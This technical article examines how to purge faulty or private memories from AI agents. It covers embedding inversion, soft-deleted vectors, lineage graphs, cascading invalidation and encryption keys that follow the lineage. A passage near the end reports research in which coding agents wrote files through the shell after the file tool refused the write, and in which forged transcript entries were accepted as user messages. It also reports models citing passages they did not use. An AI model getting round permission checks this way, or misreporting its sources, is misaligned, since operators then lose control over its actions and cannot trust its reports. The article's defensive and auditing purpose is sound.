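The embedding of s1 encodes the false rule together with four sound records. Subtracting the embedding of r4 would not recover the embedding of the sound records, even if the embedding model simply added up the vectors of a text's parts. Suppose the faulty part is (1, 0) and the sound part is (0, 1), so their sum is (1, 1). Systems usually scale embeddings to length 1, which makes the stored vector (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting the faulty part gives (−0.29, 0.71), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.92 to the sound part. To get the exact answer, the operator would need the original length of the sum, which is lost in scaling.

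Real embedding models typically compute a vector for each word or word fragment in light of the whole text and then combine these vectors, rather than adding up separate parts. The vector for "avoidable" in s1 depends partly on the sentence about approvals beside it, so the fault also affects the vectors of words that aren't themselves faulty.

In an experiment by Ameur and colleagues, an attacker could still identify some deleted content from the embeddings of derived memories. The researchers deleted 35 planted secrets and made the original messages unreadable. The attacker then compared each true sentence with 99 decoys that differed in their numbers and invented words. For 8 of the 35 secrets, the remaining vectors were closest to the true sentence, compared with about one in a hundred expected by chance. However, the attacker knew the sentence templates, and some of the remaining vectors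 belonged to extracted facts that copied the secret outright, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of blending.

The only reliable way to correct the embedding of s1 is to write a clean summary first and embed that.

### Reconstructing text from deleted embeddings

Leftover embeddings can also make deleted content recoverable, because an attacker can turn many of them back into text. The usual tool is Vec2Text, which combines two language models. The first generates a draft of the text from the embedding. The second repeatedly compares the draft's embedding with the target embedding and revises the draft to bring the two closer.

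Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on three current embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of one short sentence. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general requests exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. The rates were 31.6% and 18.5% for Mistral's model, and 14.8% and 11.1% for an older open model. The health requests shared much of their phrasing, which may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained one version of one attack per model, so the figures don't show which model is safer in general. They also didn't test long texts such as summaries.

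In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) applied the attack to soft-deleted embeddings. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems and deleted 10%. In ChromaDB, a vector database, the files stayed the same size and they extracted all 500 deleted vectors intact. The HNSW index they used from the FAISS search library has no delete function. They couldn't extract vectors from Weaviate, another vector database, but its files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the vectors were still there.

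The reconstructions of the Wikipedia records shared little wording with the originals, scoring 0.207 on ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts' words, in order, from 0 to 1. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, they scored 0.858, compared with 0.606 for unrelated phrases. The attack recovered 25.5% of names and 46.4% of places from 98 biographies of living people.

In a test with 1,000 invented patient records, an attack on the embeddings recovered the patient's surname in 49.9% of records, the diagnosis in 28.0% and drug names in only 3.4%. It never recovered record numbers or birth dates. A rule such as "large refunds need no approval" resembles a diagnosis more than a record number, so an attacker might well recover its gist, though that does little harm if the rule is merely wrong.

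The attack also depends on a match between the inversion model and its target. When Chakraborttii and colleagues attacked OpenAI embeddings with a tool trained for a different model, the ROUGE-L score was 0.020. On real intensive-care notes, the score was at most 0.009 until they trained the tool on medical text. Their reconstructions also scored well when compared with the originals using other embedding models, but that shows only that the texts were similar in meaning. It doesn't support their claim that an attacker can succeed without knowing which embedding model the victim used. Elaasar and Lopes trained a separate pair of models for each embedding model. For OpenAI's, this took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a determined thief could manage.

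### Search before and after true deletion

Chakraborttii and colleagues also measured whether deleted nodes affect searches. They built an index of 1,000 embeddings, chose 50 to delete and ran 100 queries close to each one. Queries averaged 672.7 distance calculations both before and after soft deletion, because the software still walks through flagged nodes. After true deletion the average fell to 669.9, and the time per query fell from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. A user would be unlikely to notice a difference of 1.5 microseconds over a network.

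Chakraborttii and colleagues found a much larger difference in the results, with soft deletion and true deletion returning different sets of neighbours for 95% of queries. They conclude that the deleted records still influence searches. However, the test made a difference very likely, because every query lay beside a deleted vector that would normally rank first. If the software fetches a fixed number of results and then drops the deleted one, its list is one entry short, whereas true deletion fills that place with the next neighbour. The two lists would then differ almost every time, even if the deleted node had no effect on the search's route. A support agent would still get one memory fewer about refunds, which a developer can fix by fetching a few extra results.

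### Destroying the key

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a fix called epoch key rotation. When a user asks for deletion, the software encrypts the user's vectors, destroys the key and creates a new key for later writes. It also signs a record of the event for auditors. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and the attack recovered nothing afterward. Encrypted vectors look like random noise, so a better inversion tool wouldn't recover anything either.

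The method has several limits. The prototype keeps its key records in SQLite, a small database that doesn't wipe deleted rows, so a deleted key could survive on disk. Anyone who copied the vectors before the rotation can still invert them. The signed record is evidence that a rotation took place, but it doesn't rule out that someone kept a copy of the key. Encrypted nodes stay in the graph as noise until a repair removes them, and in the researchers' comparison the share of correct results among the top ten fell from 100% to 90.4%.

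The same comparison counts rebuilding the index as a failure, with a reconstruction score as high as for soft deletion, because it assumes the attacker copied the old file before the rebuild. The comparison is uneven, since an attacker who copied the vectors before a key rotation would also succeed. A rebuild removes the deleted vectors from the live index, provided the software also deletes the old file.

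Destroying a deleted record's encryption key leaves the memories derived from that record readable. When Ameur and colleagues tested epoch keys on agent memory, 22 of the 35 deleted secrets still leaked through summaries, facts and their vectors. They closed this gap with keys that follow the lineage from each record to the memories derived from it.

### Does a change in search results mean residue?

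Two months later, in *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) claimed that deleted records keep influencing an application even when no search returns them. They stored 500 invented patient records in ChromaDB and, for each of 18 target records, found a query that ranked the target first. They averaged the top five embeddings, deleted the target and measured how far the average moved. Over 54 trials the median movement, which they call centroid drift, was 0.1522. Deleting a record from the same topic cluster but outside the top five gave a median of 0.0412. Deleting the target caused the larger drift in 53 of the 54 trials.

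This measure compares results before and after deletion. A perfect deletion would also move the average, because the target was in the top five before and another record has to take its place. Let *x* be the target, *n*₁ to *n*₄ the other results, and *n*₅ the record that moves up. Then

drift = ‖(*x* + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄)/5 − (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ + *n*₄ + *n*₅)/5‖ = ‖*x* − *n*₅‖/5.

A drift of 0.1522 therefore means that *x* and *n*₅ were 0.761 apart. For embeddings of length 1, this is a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which is unremarkable for two records on the same topic. The gap between target and control narrowed when Mukkuzhi and colleagues looked at more results because the average then divides the same distance by a larger number.

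They also rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted record, and the drift was still 0.1522. Apart from the random layers and the order of insertion, a graph built only from the surviving records is the one that would have existed if the record had never entered, although they argue that a rebuild can't restore that graph. If traces in the old graph had caused the drift, the rebuild should have reduced it, so the drift evidently comes from the record's absence.

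Two figures in the paper are harder to explain. In an exact search, deleting a control record from outside the top five would have changed nothing, yet the median drift was 0.0412. The approximate search may have taken a different route after the deletion, which would be a real but small effect of the graph. Mukkuzhi and colleagues also report that restoring the old links at deletion time cut the drift to 0.0012. By the formula above, a drift that small would require the replacement record to be almost identical to the deleted one, so this test may have used a different baseline.

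When operators delete faulty content, they want the search results to change. Once r4 is gone, a question about refunds should retrieve a different record, but that could be s1, which repeats the false rule, or a sound record that doesn't answer the question. In an exploratory test by Mukkuzhi and colleagues, a small Llama model that received neighbouring records in place of the deleted one gave patients wrong instructions with high confidence. That harm comes from a gap in the agent's knowledge, which the operator can close by adding the correct rule.

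### History tables, caches and backups

Deletion can also miss copies outside the index. Ameur and colleagues tested Mem0 with its default files by giving it six user messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, including a door code. Mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers then searched for each topic to be forgotten and deleted every match, which removed three memories. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in the files. They were in the vector store's SQLite file and in the history database, where Mem0's delete operation writes the text of deleted memories by design.

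In a longer run with 60 messages and a larger model, Mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, but six secrets remained in the history database. Both demonstrations used one version of one product, and they don't show that an agent would read the files.

Leftover copies become dangerous when software puts them back into use. HNSW software may offer an undelete function. In the test with 35 secrets, Ameur and colleagues undeleted the flagged vectors and could identify 26 of the secrets from them. A more ordinary risk is re-indexing. If an operator deletes a vector but leaves its text in the main table, the text will get a new embedding when the company next changes its embedding model and re-indexes everything. The faulty text then becomes searchable again, although no one meant to restore it.

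Software often caches embeddings to save money, which can cause a similar problem. If the cache looks up embeddings by the memory's identifier, it returns the old vector for the corrected text. Looking them up by the text itself avoids this, because the corrected text has no entry yet. A purge should clear cached embeddings together with index rows, as the agent program OpenClaw does.

Restoring a backup made before a purge brings back the purged texts and vectors without their deletion flags. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that a backup copy gave an attacker the same reconstructions as the original file. An operator concerned with wrong content doesn't have to rewrite old backups, but does need to keep a list of purged memories outside them and reapply it before agents use a restored store. Identifiers alone may not be enough, since a document can get a new one when the pipeline imports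 it again. A hash of the text, a short code computed from its exact characters, would catch an identical copy but not a paraphrase.

### Which leftovers to fix first

The order of repairs depends on whether the operator wants to end the content's influence or make it unrecoverable.

| Leftover | Affects answers now? | What can revive it | Exposes the content to a thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old embedding of a corrected text | Yes | Nothing needed, it is already in use | Yes, if inversion works |
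| Embedding of a faulty blended summary | Yes, with the summary | Nothing needed, it is already in use | In part |
| Soft-deleted vector | Rarely, through missing results | Undelete | Yes, if inversion works |
| Text in a history table | No | A tool that reads the history | Yes, word for word |
| Cached embedding | When the software reuses it | An edit or a re-index | Yes, if inversion works |
| Backup | No | A restore | Yes, word for word |

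For the refund rule, an operator should start with the first two rows and then make sure nothing can restore the copies in the other rows. For private content, all six rows need attention. If the private content is also false, the operator should start with the live copies because the agent may be acting on them.

When the text of a memory changes, the following order keeps the agent from retrieving a mixture of old and new.

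1. Exclude the memory from search.
2. Correct its text in the main table and give it a new version number. If it is a derived memory, correct its sources first, so s1 comes before s2, f1 and n1.
3. Clear any cached embedding of the old version.
4. Compute a new embedding from the saved text, using the same embedding model as the rest of the index. Vectors from different models aren't comparable.
5. Write the new vector, the version number and any copy of the text that the vector database keeps, then delete the old vector.
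6. Read the entry back, check that the text and the vector have the same version, and allow searches to return it.
7. If the content was private, compact or rebuild the index, delete the old files and wipe the history.
8. Make a new backup, and note which older ones still contain the fault.

The text comes before the vector because software can always recompute an embedding from its text, but recovering text from an embedding is unreliable. Ameur and colleagues rely on this in their system, which re-embeds the surviving memories from their text if a crash interrupts a deletion. If the process above stops after the second step, the memory is temporarily missing from search, but no agent sees the old rule.

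If a faulty release wrote thousands of memories, rebuilding the index makes more sense than repairing it entry by entry. The operator can correct the texts, embed them again, build a new index beside the old one, and switch searches over in a single step. The old index stays in use until the switch, so the operator has to flag its faulty entries before the work begins.

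## Recording which memories came from which

The repairs in the last two sections all start from a list of faulty memories. An operator who discovers that r4 is wrong knows only one entry on that list, and a text search won't find all the others. The operator can get the full list only if the pipeline records which memories it used each time it writes a new one.

### The lineage graph

This record forms a directed graph in which each memory is a point. If the pipeline used one memory to write another, an arrow runs from the first, called a parent, to the second. Raw records have no parents. Editing notes in place can create loops, which a pipeline can avoid by saving each edit as a new memory, with the old version as one of its parents.

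In the support agent's store, following the arrows from r4 leads to s1, then to s2 and f1, then to n1. Ameur and colleagues call a set of roots together with all its descendants the lineage closure, which they write as Cl. Without the embeddings, Cl({r4}) = {r4, s1, s2, f1, n1}. If the fault had first appeared in s2, the closure would be only {s2, f1, n1}, and s1 could stay.

Computing a closure is a routine graph search. The difficult part is deciding when to draw an arrow.

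### What counts as a parent

Ameur and colleagues, who call their erasure system Linera, compare two rules for recording a memory's parents. Under the sound rule, the software records everything in the writer's context as a parent, including the new messages, any earlier messages and every retrieved memory. Under the attributed rule, it records only the items that an attribution function classifies as contributors. In their experiments, these were the three context items whose embeddings were closest to that of the new memory.

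The attributed rule can fail for the summary s1. Because s1 mentions same-day payment, a nine-day wait and refunds to the original card, its three closest parents could well be r1, r2 and r5. The software would then draw no arrow from r4 to s1, and a purge starting at r4 would stop at r4.

The sound rule requires only a hook that can read the prompt, not a judgement about what influenced the model. For Mem0, the hook took about 140 lines of code. It records every memory that Mem0 retrieves during a call as a parent of whatever Mem0 then saves. The drawback is that retrieved memories the model ignored also count as parents.

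A better attribution function might avoid both problems. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, a defence against instructions that attackers plant in agent memory, start from everything in the context and give each arrow a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The weight can be 1 for every item, which amounts to the sound rule. It can also come from a second language model that scores each item's influence, or from the writer's internal attention values, which requires a model with open weights. Each memory *c* then gets a distrust level between 0 (trusted) and 3 (from an outside source):

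distrust(*c*) = max over parents *p* of [*w*(*p*, *c*) > τ] · distrust(*p*),

where the square bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise.

Errors in the weights add up along a chain. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives five successive arrows weights of 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, each 0.7 times the one before. With a threshold of 0.3, distrust passes along four arrows and stops at the fifth. They scripted these weights, so the simulation doesn't show how quickly a real judge's scores would fall. When no parent exceeds the threshold, their software treats the memory as trusted, which is a bad default for a purge because a memory with unclear sources may well be faulty. Ouyang and Hou note that a developer can reverse this default, though that would cause more false alarms. Their judge also considers at most 20 candidates, while the memories in Linera's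 first test had 24.8 parents on average.

Another approach is to remove one item from the context and measure how much less likely the model's output becomes. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this on a related question, whether an answer came from the supplied passages or from the model's training. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In agent memory, it may also credit neither r4 nor s1 when both are in the context, because removing either one leaves the false rule in place.

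### The context-confinement lemma

Ameur and colleagues justify the sound rule with a short proof. They treat the writer as a function W(ctx, θ, ω) of its context, its trained weights θ and the random numbers ω it uses to choose words. They assume that the raw records are statistically independent and that the software follows the sound rule. They then prove that, for any raw record *s*, the contents of all memories outside Cl({*s*}) depend only on the other raw records, θ and ω, so changing *s* would not change them.

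The proof goes through the memories in the order the pipeline created them. Any raw record other than *s* is independent of *s* by assumption. A derived memory outside the closure has no parent in the closure, or it would be in the closure too. Under the sound rule, its parents made up its whole context, so that context contained only memories already shown to be independent of *s*. The weights and random numbers are also independent of *s*, so the derived memory is too.

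Suppose the pipeline also wrote a summary s3 from only r6, r7 and r8. No path leads from r4 to s3, so r4's content could not have affected s3, and the operator can keep s3 without reading it. Under the attributed rule, the lack of a path does not prove this, because the context may have contained an item that is not listed as a parent.

The lemma applies to wrong rules as well as secrets, but the three limits that Ameur and colleagues point out are more likely to matter for wrong rules.

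- **The model's weights.** If the company trained its writer on the help pages, the writer may state the false refund rule without r4 in its context.
- **Other sources.** If r7 is a message from a customer who quotes the help page, memories written from r7 can contain the rule too. The closure of r4 doesn't include r7, so the operator has to find r7 and make it a second root. A door code may appear in one message, but many people can read and repeat a wrong help page.
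- **Copies outside the system.** The agent may have emailed the rule to a customer or exported it to another product. If the customer replies and quotes the email, the rule returns as a new raw record with no parents.

The proof also treats as given which memories the pipeline wrote and what it retrieved for each, but a record can affect either without being in the final context. In *Generative Agents*, for example, a highly rated false record could trigger a reflection early or shape the questions the model searches with. To follow the sound rule there, the software would have to store each question as a derived memory, with the 100 records it came from as parents, and make the question a parent of every insight it led to.

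### Testing the two rules with planted secrets

Ameur and colleagues tested both rules on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations between two people. Their largest test covered all ten conversations, with 272 sessions and 5,953 turns. They planted 71 secrets, such as a door code with an invented building manager's name. For each session, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, received the three most similar earlier memories and wrote a summary and up to eight facts. A second version of the pipeline extracted up to three facts from every four consecutive turns, without retrieving earlier memories.

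They saved every prompt and output, so each deletion scheme worked on the same texts. The user then asked for the 71 turns to be forgotten, and an attacker obtained all the files and the current encryption keys. The attacker searched for the exact secret, tried to identify it from the remaining vectors, and looked for its topic, such as "door code", in memories whose writer had seen the secret. The table shows how many of the 71 secrets leaked in at least one of these ways.

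| Scheme | Writer sees whole sessions | Writer sees four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion, with a soft-deleted vector | 70 | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory, or for each period | 67 | 69 |
| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 | 0 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 | 0 |

With separate keys, the leaks came from the writer's copies. With the session writer, these copies contained the exact secret in 60 of 71 cases. All 13 leaks under the attributed rule were topics. In an earlier run with a 1.5-billion-parameter writer, 3 of 35 topics leaked, and Ameur and colleagues found that the attribution function had missed turns that the model included in a summary. In that run, the sound rule erased 526 items and the attributed rule erased 56.

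The zeros for the sound rule mostly confirm that the software matches the proof. The secrets were random numbers and invented words, so the model could not have known them from training and no other turn repeated them. A wrong refund rule could also be in the training data or in other turns. The 13 topic leaks are the closest parallel to faulty content, because even a paraphrase of a wrong rule can cause harm. But a memory can mention a door code without revealing it, so 13 of 71 is not the rate at which faults would survive.

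### How much a purge erases

Because the sound rule counts everything in the context as a source, it erases many memories that the forgotten turn never affected. Ameur and colleagues use the term "forgetting radius" for the share of derived memories that are lost. When they forgot a random 1% of the turns, the session writer lost 73.0% of its derived memories, and the writer with four-turn windows lost 3.8%.

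The difference comes from fan-in, the number of raw records behind a memory. Suppose the operator removes each raw record with probability *p*, independently of the others. A derived memory with fan-in *f* survives only if all *f* records survive, and each does so with probability 1 − *p*. The chance of survival is therefore

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

For *p* = 1% and *f* = 4, this is 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so about 4% of such memories are lost. For *f* = 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366, so about 63% are lost.

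The session writer had a mean fan-in of 181.5, for which the formula predicts a loss of 84%. The measured loss was lower, at 73.0%, because fan-in varies a lot between memories. If half the memories have a fan-in of 4 and half have 196, the mean is 100 but the expected loss is only 45%, because most memories with a fan-in of 4 survive. Ameur and colleagues averaged the formula over the actual fan-ins, which gave 77.2%. For four-turn windows, they predicted a loss of 3.8% and measured the same.

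They also varied the window on two conversations with the 1.5-billion-parameter writer. In this table, F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answers before any forgetting and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writer's context | Calls to the model | Mean fan-in | Erased at 1% | Erased at 10% | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 409 | 2.0 | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
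| 4 turns | 214 | 3.8 | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 116 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 70 | 11.7 | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| Whole session and earlier memories | 38 | 126.2 | 64.4% | 100.0% | 12.9 |

Small windows gave better answers here, possibly because a small model leaves out more when it summarises a long text. They need more calls, though each call is short. The test also favours small windows because its questions are about the content of conversations. An agent that needs reflections like f1 has to combine material from several sessions, which increases the fan-in.

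With Mem0's default settings, the sound rule deletes many memories because the extraction prompt includes the last ten messages. When Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to Mem0 and forgot two of six messages, 1 of the 11 memories survived. In a run with 60 messages, 3 of 130 survived.

Real faults are rarely a random 1% of the records. A single bad record is one root, and in the first LoCoMo run, forgetting one turn erased 58.2 of the 967 derived memories on average and 234 at most. Faulty records that arrive together, such as the chunks of one bad document, probably share many descendants, so purging them should erase fewer memories than the formula predicts. The operator can also check the records in a faulty record's closure instead of deleting them all, in which case a large closure means more checking.

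### Answer quality after erasure

With the 7-billion-parameter session writer, Ameur and colleagues measured how losing memories affected question answering. The model answered up to 1,323 questions from derived memories alone. F1 was 27.8 before any forgetting and 13.8 after the sound rule erased the descendants of 1% of the turns. The writer then summarised the 169 affected sessions again from the surviving material, which took 19 minutes and returned F1 to 27.9. Forgetting 10% of the turns lowered F1 to 2.0, and summarising again raised it to 27.3. With four-turn windows, forgetting 1% lowered F1 only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 windows restored it to 31.8.

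In the 1% test with the session writer, 831 of 2,229 memories survived. This 63% loss is less than the 73.0% average over three random draws, so the drop to 13.8 may understate the typical damage. The scores also leave out questions that depended on the forgotten turns, because the agent was supposed to lose those answers. After a fault, the operator cares most about these questions, such as who approves large refunds.

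Keeping the original turns reduces the loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter writer, Ameur and colleagues measured how often a search found material from the right session. When the store held only derived memories, forgetting 1% of the turns lowered this rate from 63.2% to 18.9%. When the store also held the original turns, the rate fell from 79.5% to 70.2%.

### Keys that follow the lineage

Linera uses the lineage graph to make every descendant unreadable without looking for it. It encrypts each memory with its own key, and the key of a derived memory depends on the keys of its parents:

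key(s1) = H(key(r1), key(r2), key(r3), key(r4), key(r5), F(S, s1)).

H is a one-way function, S is a short master secret, and F(S, *x*) is a random-looking value that the software can compute for any memory *x*. The key of a raw record *x* is F(S, *x*).

F is a puncturable function, which means the software can replace S with a new secret that still gives the right value for every memory except one. If it punctures S at r4, nobody can compute key(r4). Without key(r4) nobody can compute key(s1), without key(s1) nobody can compute key(s2), and so on to f1 and n1. Copies in old backups also become unreadable, as long as nobody kept the old S. Because each derived memory has its own term F(S, *x*), the operator can also puncture at f1, which makes f1 and n1 unreadable and leaves the summaries intact.

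The software encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all the memories in it. It rebuilds a group when a memory is removed from it. In the first LoCoMo run, a forget request took about 5.7 milliseconds.

For a wrong rule, this is more than the operator needs, and it can't be undone if r4 turns out to have been correct. Encryption along the lineage makes more sense for content that is both private and false. The graph stays readable, so a thief can see how many memories came from the deleted record, and the operator can see which sessions to rewrite.

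### How lineage goes missing

If an arrow is missing, the lemma fails and a purge that relies on the graph stops too early. Zhao and colleagues report that their repair leaves no invalidated memory in use, but they assume complete lineage. In practice, lineage can go missing in several ways.

Some pipelines don't record everything the model was given when it wrote a memory. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that handle images as well as text. When a model extracts facts from an exchange, it is also given recent exchanges from the same session so that it can work out what words such as "it" refer to. The software stores only the current exchange as the fact's source. If a customer writes "do the same for my other order", the resulting fact may contain a refund rule that came only from an earlier message. The stored link serves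 its purpose of finding the conversation again, but a purge of the earlier message would miss the fact.

Agents can also bypass the recording when they write to memory. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which can edit files through a dedicated tool or with shell commands. Access checks were built into the individual tools, so an agent could still make a write through the shell after the file tool refused it. The paper tested permissions, but a lineage hook attached to the file tool would also miss writes made through the shell. If an agent added a line to its notes that way, the hook would not record what the agent had read. Ameur and colleagues warn that tools which read memory outside the framework also bypass their hook.

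An entry's recorded origin can be false. When Li and colleagues put a forged entry into a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user.

Comparing the store before and after a session can reveal unrecorded writes. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, uses this comparison, rather than tool arguments or the agent's own reports, to confirm what an agent has saved. An operator could run the same comparison regularly and look for new entries with no recorded lineage. The comparison doesn't show where an entry came from, so it is safest to assume that everything the agent read in that session is a parent.

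People cause similar gaps when they edit memories by hand. Suppose a support manager reads f1 on a dashboard and types a new note based on it. If the software stores the note without parents, it looks like a raw record, and a purge that starts at r4 will skip it. The dashboard could apply the sound rule here by recording every memory on the screen as a parent of the note. It would still miss anything the manager remembered from the day before.

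Entries older than the tracking system have no parents on record either. The software should mark their lineage as unknown, because an empty list would suggest that they are raw records. Dates can narrow the search, since a memory can't derive from a record that arrived later. If r4 arrived on 3 March, any entry last changed before that date can't derive from it. Untracked entries written after that date may derive from r4, and so may everything derived from them.

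Asking the model for its sources is an unreliable way to fill the gaps. Abbas and colleagues gave models questions with five retrieved passages and looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have relied on its training. Depending on the model, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The four largest models still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of those claims, although no passage contained the value any longer. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance. These were public facts that a model could have learned in training, so the rate for a company's private refund policy is probably lower.

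*Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a model could report if an answer had come from a document or from its own knowledge. Changing or removing the document after the model answered did not change its report, but when stored internal state was transplanted from another run, the report followed that state. The model was evidently using a trace left over from answering, not rereading the document. The trace was related to the source the model had used, so the report is better than a guess. But it only distinguishes a document from the model's own knowledge, and doesn't identify which of 25 memories shaped a summary.

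Citations that a model writes while it creates a memory have gaps as well. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a memory that marks an item as out of date when a record the writer cited, or another message in the same thread, changes. It missed 16.9% of the items that needed a new value after records changed, and 32.4% after the user changed a definition. Most of the misses involved records that became relevant only after the pipeline had written the item. For example, a list of "important contacts" becomes wrong when a new person has enough meetings to qualify. The sound rule would miss these cases too, because lineage covers only what existed when the item was written. It can find the memories that a bad record influenced, but not those that a new, correct record should change.

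### Recording the writer's version

If a faulty release of the memory writer produced s2 and f1 from correct records, the graph described so far doesn't show the fault, because no arrow links them to that release.

One solution is to add the release to the graph as a point, with an arrow to every memory it wrote. If a faulty release wrote s2 and f1, its closure is s2, f1 and n1. The lemma's argument still works if the release is treated as another source. Ameur and colleagues didn't test this because each of their runs used a single writer.

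The version has to identify everything that affects the output, including the exact model, the full prompt and the settings that control how many memories the writer sees. A general model name isn't enough if the provider can switch it to a new model. A hash can confirm which prompt the pipeline used only if the operator saved the prompts themselves.

Existing systems often record which agent wrote a memory but not which release of that agent. The writer field in *MemLineage* names a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system that several agents can share, stores the agent that created each memory and a list of later changes, so an operator can isolate everything one agent wrote. If the agent's identifier stays the same between releases, the operator can't separate the faulty release's memories from the sound ones and may have to withdraw them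 all.

The reference memory that Xu and colleagues built stores the writer with each item and rewrites the item whenever the writer changes. Every release therefore rewrites the whole store, which the results suggest is often unnecessary. In three switches between models with 9 to 27 billion parameters, at least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Of the 41 that failed, 32 involved values that the writer has to compute from many records under the user's own definition, such as a list of important contacts. These are good entries to check first after a suspect release, although Xu and colleagues switched between working models and didn't test a broken prompt. If the writer's version is stored with each memory, a company can leave the store alone after an ordinary release and still list every affected entry when one goes wrong.

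## Withdrawing everything derived from the fault

With a complete lineage graph, the operator can list every memory that the false refund rule could have reached. Cascading invalidation then withdraws all of them from use in four steps.

1. Find the roots. The operator traces the rule to r4, the help-page chunk, and searches the other records for independent copies. Here there are none.
2. Compute the descendants. Following the arrows from r4 leads to s1, s2, f1 and n1, and each text has an embedding.
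3. Block all five texts and their embeddings from retrieval in a single step, before any repair begins. The texts can stay on disk.
4. Decide what to replace and what to remove. A corrected chunk replaces r4. The summaries s1 and s2 describe real cases, so they are worth rewriting. The note n1 only instructs the agent to pay large refunds immediately, so it can go.

Blocking, the third step, has to come before repair, the fourth, because repairs take time. While a model is rewriting s1, a customer may ask about a 900-dollar refund, and the agent may find n1 and pay. The pipeline may also write a new memory from n1 that won't be on the list from the second step. Blocking prevents both, except that a writer that was already running may have s1 in its context and save its output after the block begins. The software therefore has to check each new memory's parents against the blocked list when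 saving it.

### Truth maintenance and DRed

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a way to handle this problem in programs that reason with explicit rules. His truth-maintenance system stores each belief with its justifications, which are the sets of other beliefs it was derived from. When a premise fails, every justification that used it fails too, but the system keeps any belief that has another justification. Suppose a refund program has two separate justifications for issuing refund 17: the amount is under 50 dollars, and a manager approved it. If the approval turns out to be a mistake, the amount still justifies the refund.

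Databases have a similar problem when they store the results of a query to avoid computing them again. If someone deletes a row, the software has to work out which stored results no longer hold. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993), in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*, proposed counting the ways the data support each result. Refund 17 would have a count of two. Withdrawing the approval would lower it to one, and the software drops a result only when its count reaches zero.

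Counting doesn't work when results can support each other. If f1 and n1 cite each other, each keeps a count of one after r4 and s1 are gone. Delete/Rederive (DRed), a second method from the same work, avoids this. According to *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017), DRed first over-deletes, removing everything that depends on the deleted row, including results with other support. It then restores whatever still follows from the remaining data. By then f1 and n1 are both gone, so neither can support the other. For refund 17, DRed would delete the conclusion and any email scheduled because of it, find that the amount is under 50 dollars, and restore both.

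Checking for other support can take more steps than the original computation. Hu and colleagues give an example in which computing the stored results takes a number of steps proportional to *n*, but the check after a deletion takes a number proportional to *n*². For *n* = 1,000, that is thousands of steps versus about a million. Their method combines DRed with counters and usually ran much faster.

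### Why a summary has only one justification

Withdrawing r4 and its descendants is like the over-deletion step in DRed, but DRed's restoring step doesn't work for blended summaries. The writer produced s1 from r1 to r5 together, so in Doyle's terms s1 has a single justification with five premises, which fails if any premise fails. Running the writer again on r1, r2, r3 and r5 produces a new text rather than restoring the old one. Someone has to check the new summary before the agent uses it, because a model, unlike a database rule, may not give the same result every time.

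An extracted fact can have more than one independent justification. Suppose the pipeline extracts "Ms Ortiz prefers email" from r6, and later extracts it again from r9 in a call whose context contained neither r6 nor anything derived from it. If r6 turns out to be unreliable, the fact still stands because r9 supports it.

To use this, the software has to store the parents of each extraction separately. Many pipelines merge duplicates and keep one combined list, such as {r6, r9}. That list doesn't show whether the fact needed both records or either would have been enough, so a cautious purge has to delete the fact if either record is faulty.

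### How MemoRepair withdraws and repairs

Zhao and colleagues' MemoRepair method applies cascading invalidation to an agent's whole memory. It stores records, cached tool outputs, summaries and skills as points in a graph with two kinds of arrow. Influence arrows run from a memory to anything the agent made from it, and only these arrows determine what a purge withdraws. Semantic arrows connect related memories to help searches. A sound record about refunds stays in use even if a semantic arrow links it to r4.

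A repair starts after a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool's interface, which Zhao and colleagues call a migration. The software finds everything derived from the affected items and puts it behind a "withdrawal barrier", which stops the agent from retrieving it. The agent can use a replacement only after it passes validation. When the researchers left out the barrier, repairs took about half as long, but the agent could still retrieve every affected item during the repair.

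The software then assigns each descendant one of four repair modes.

| Mode | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Remove | Too little sound material remains to rebuild the item |
| Recompute | The item came from fixed steps that the software can repeat, as with a cached tool output |
| Regenerate | The item is a summary, a written skill or a stored sequence of tool calls, and enough sound material remains for a new version |
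| Parametric repair | The item is a skill held in a model's weights, which needs a form of machine unlearning |

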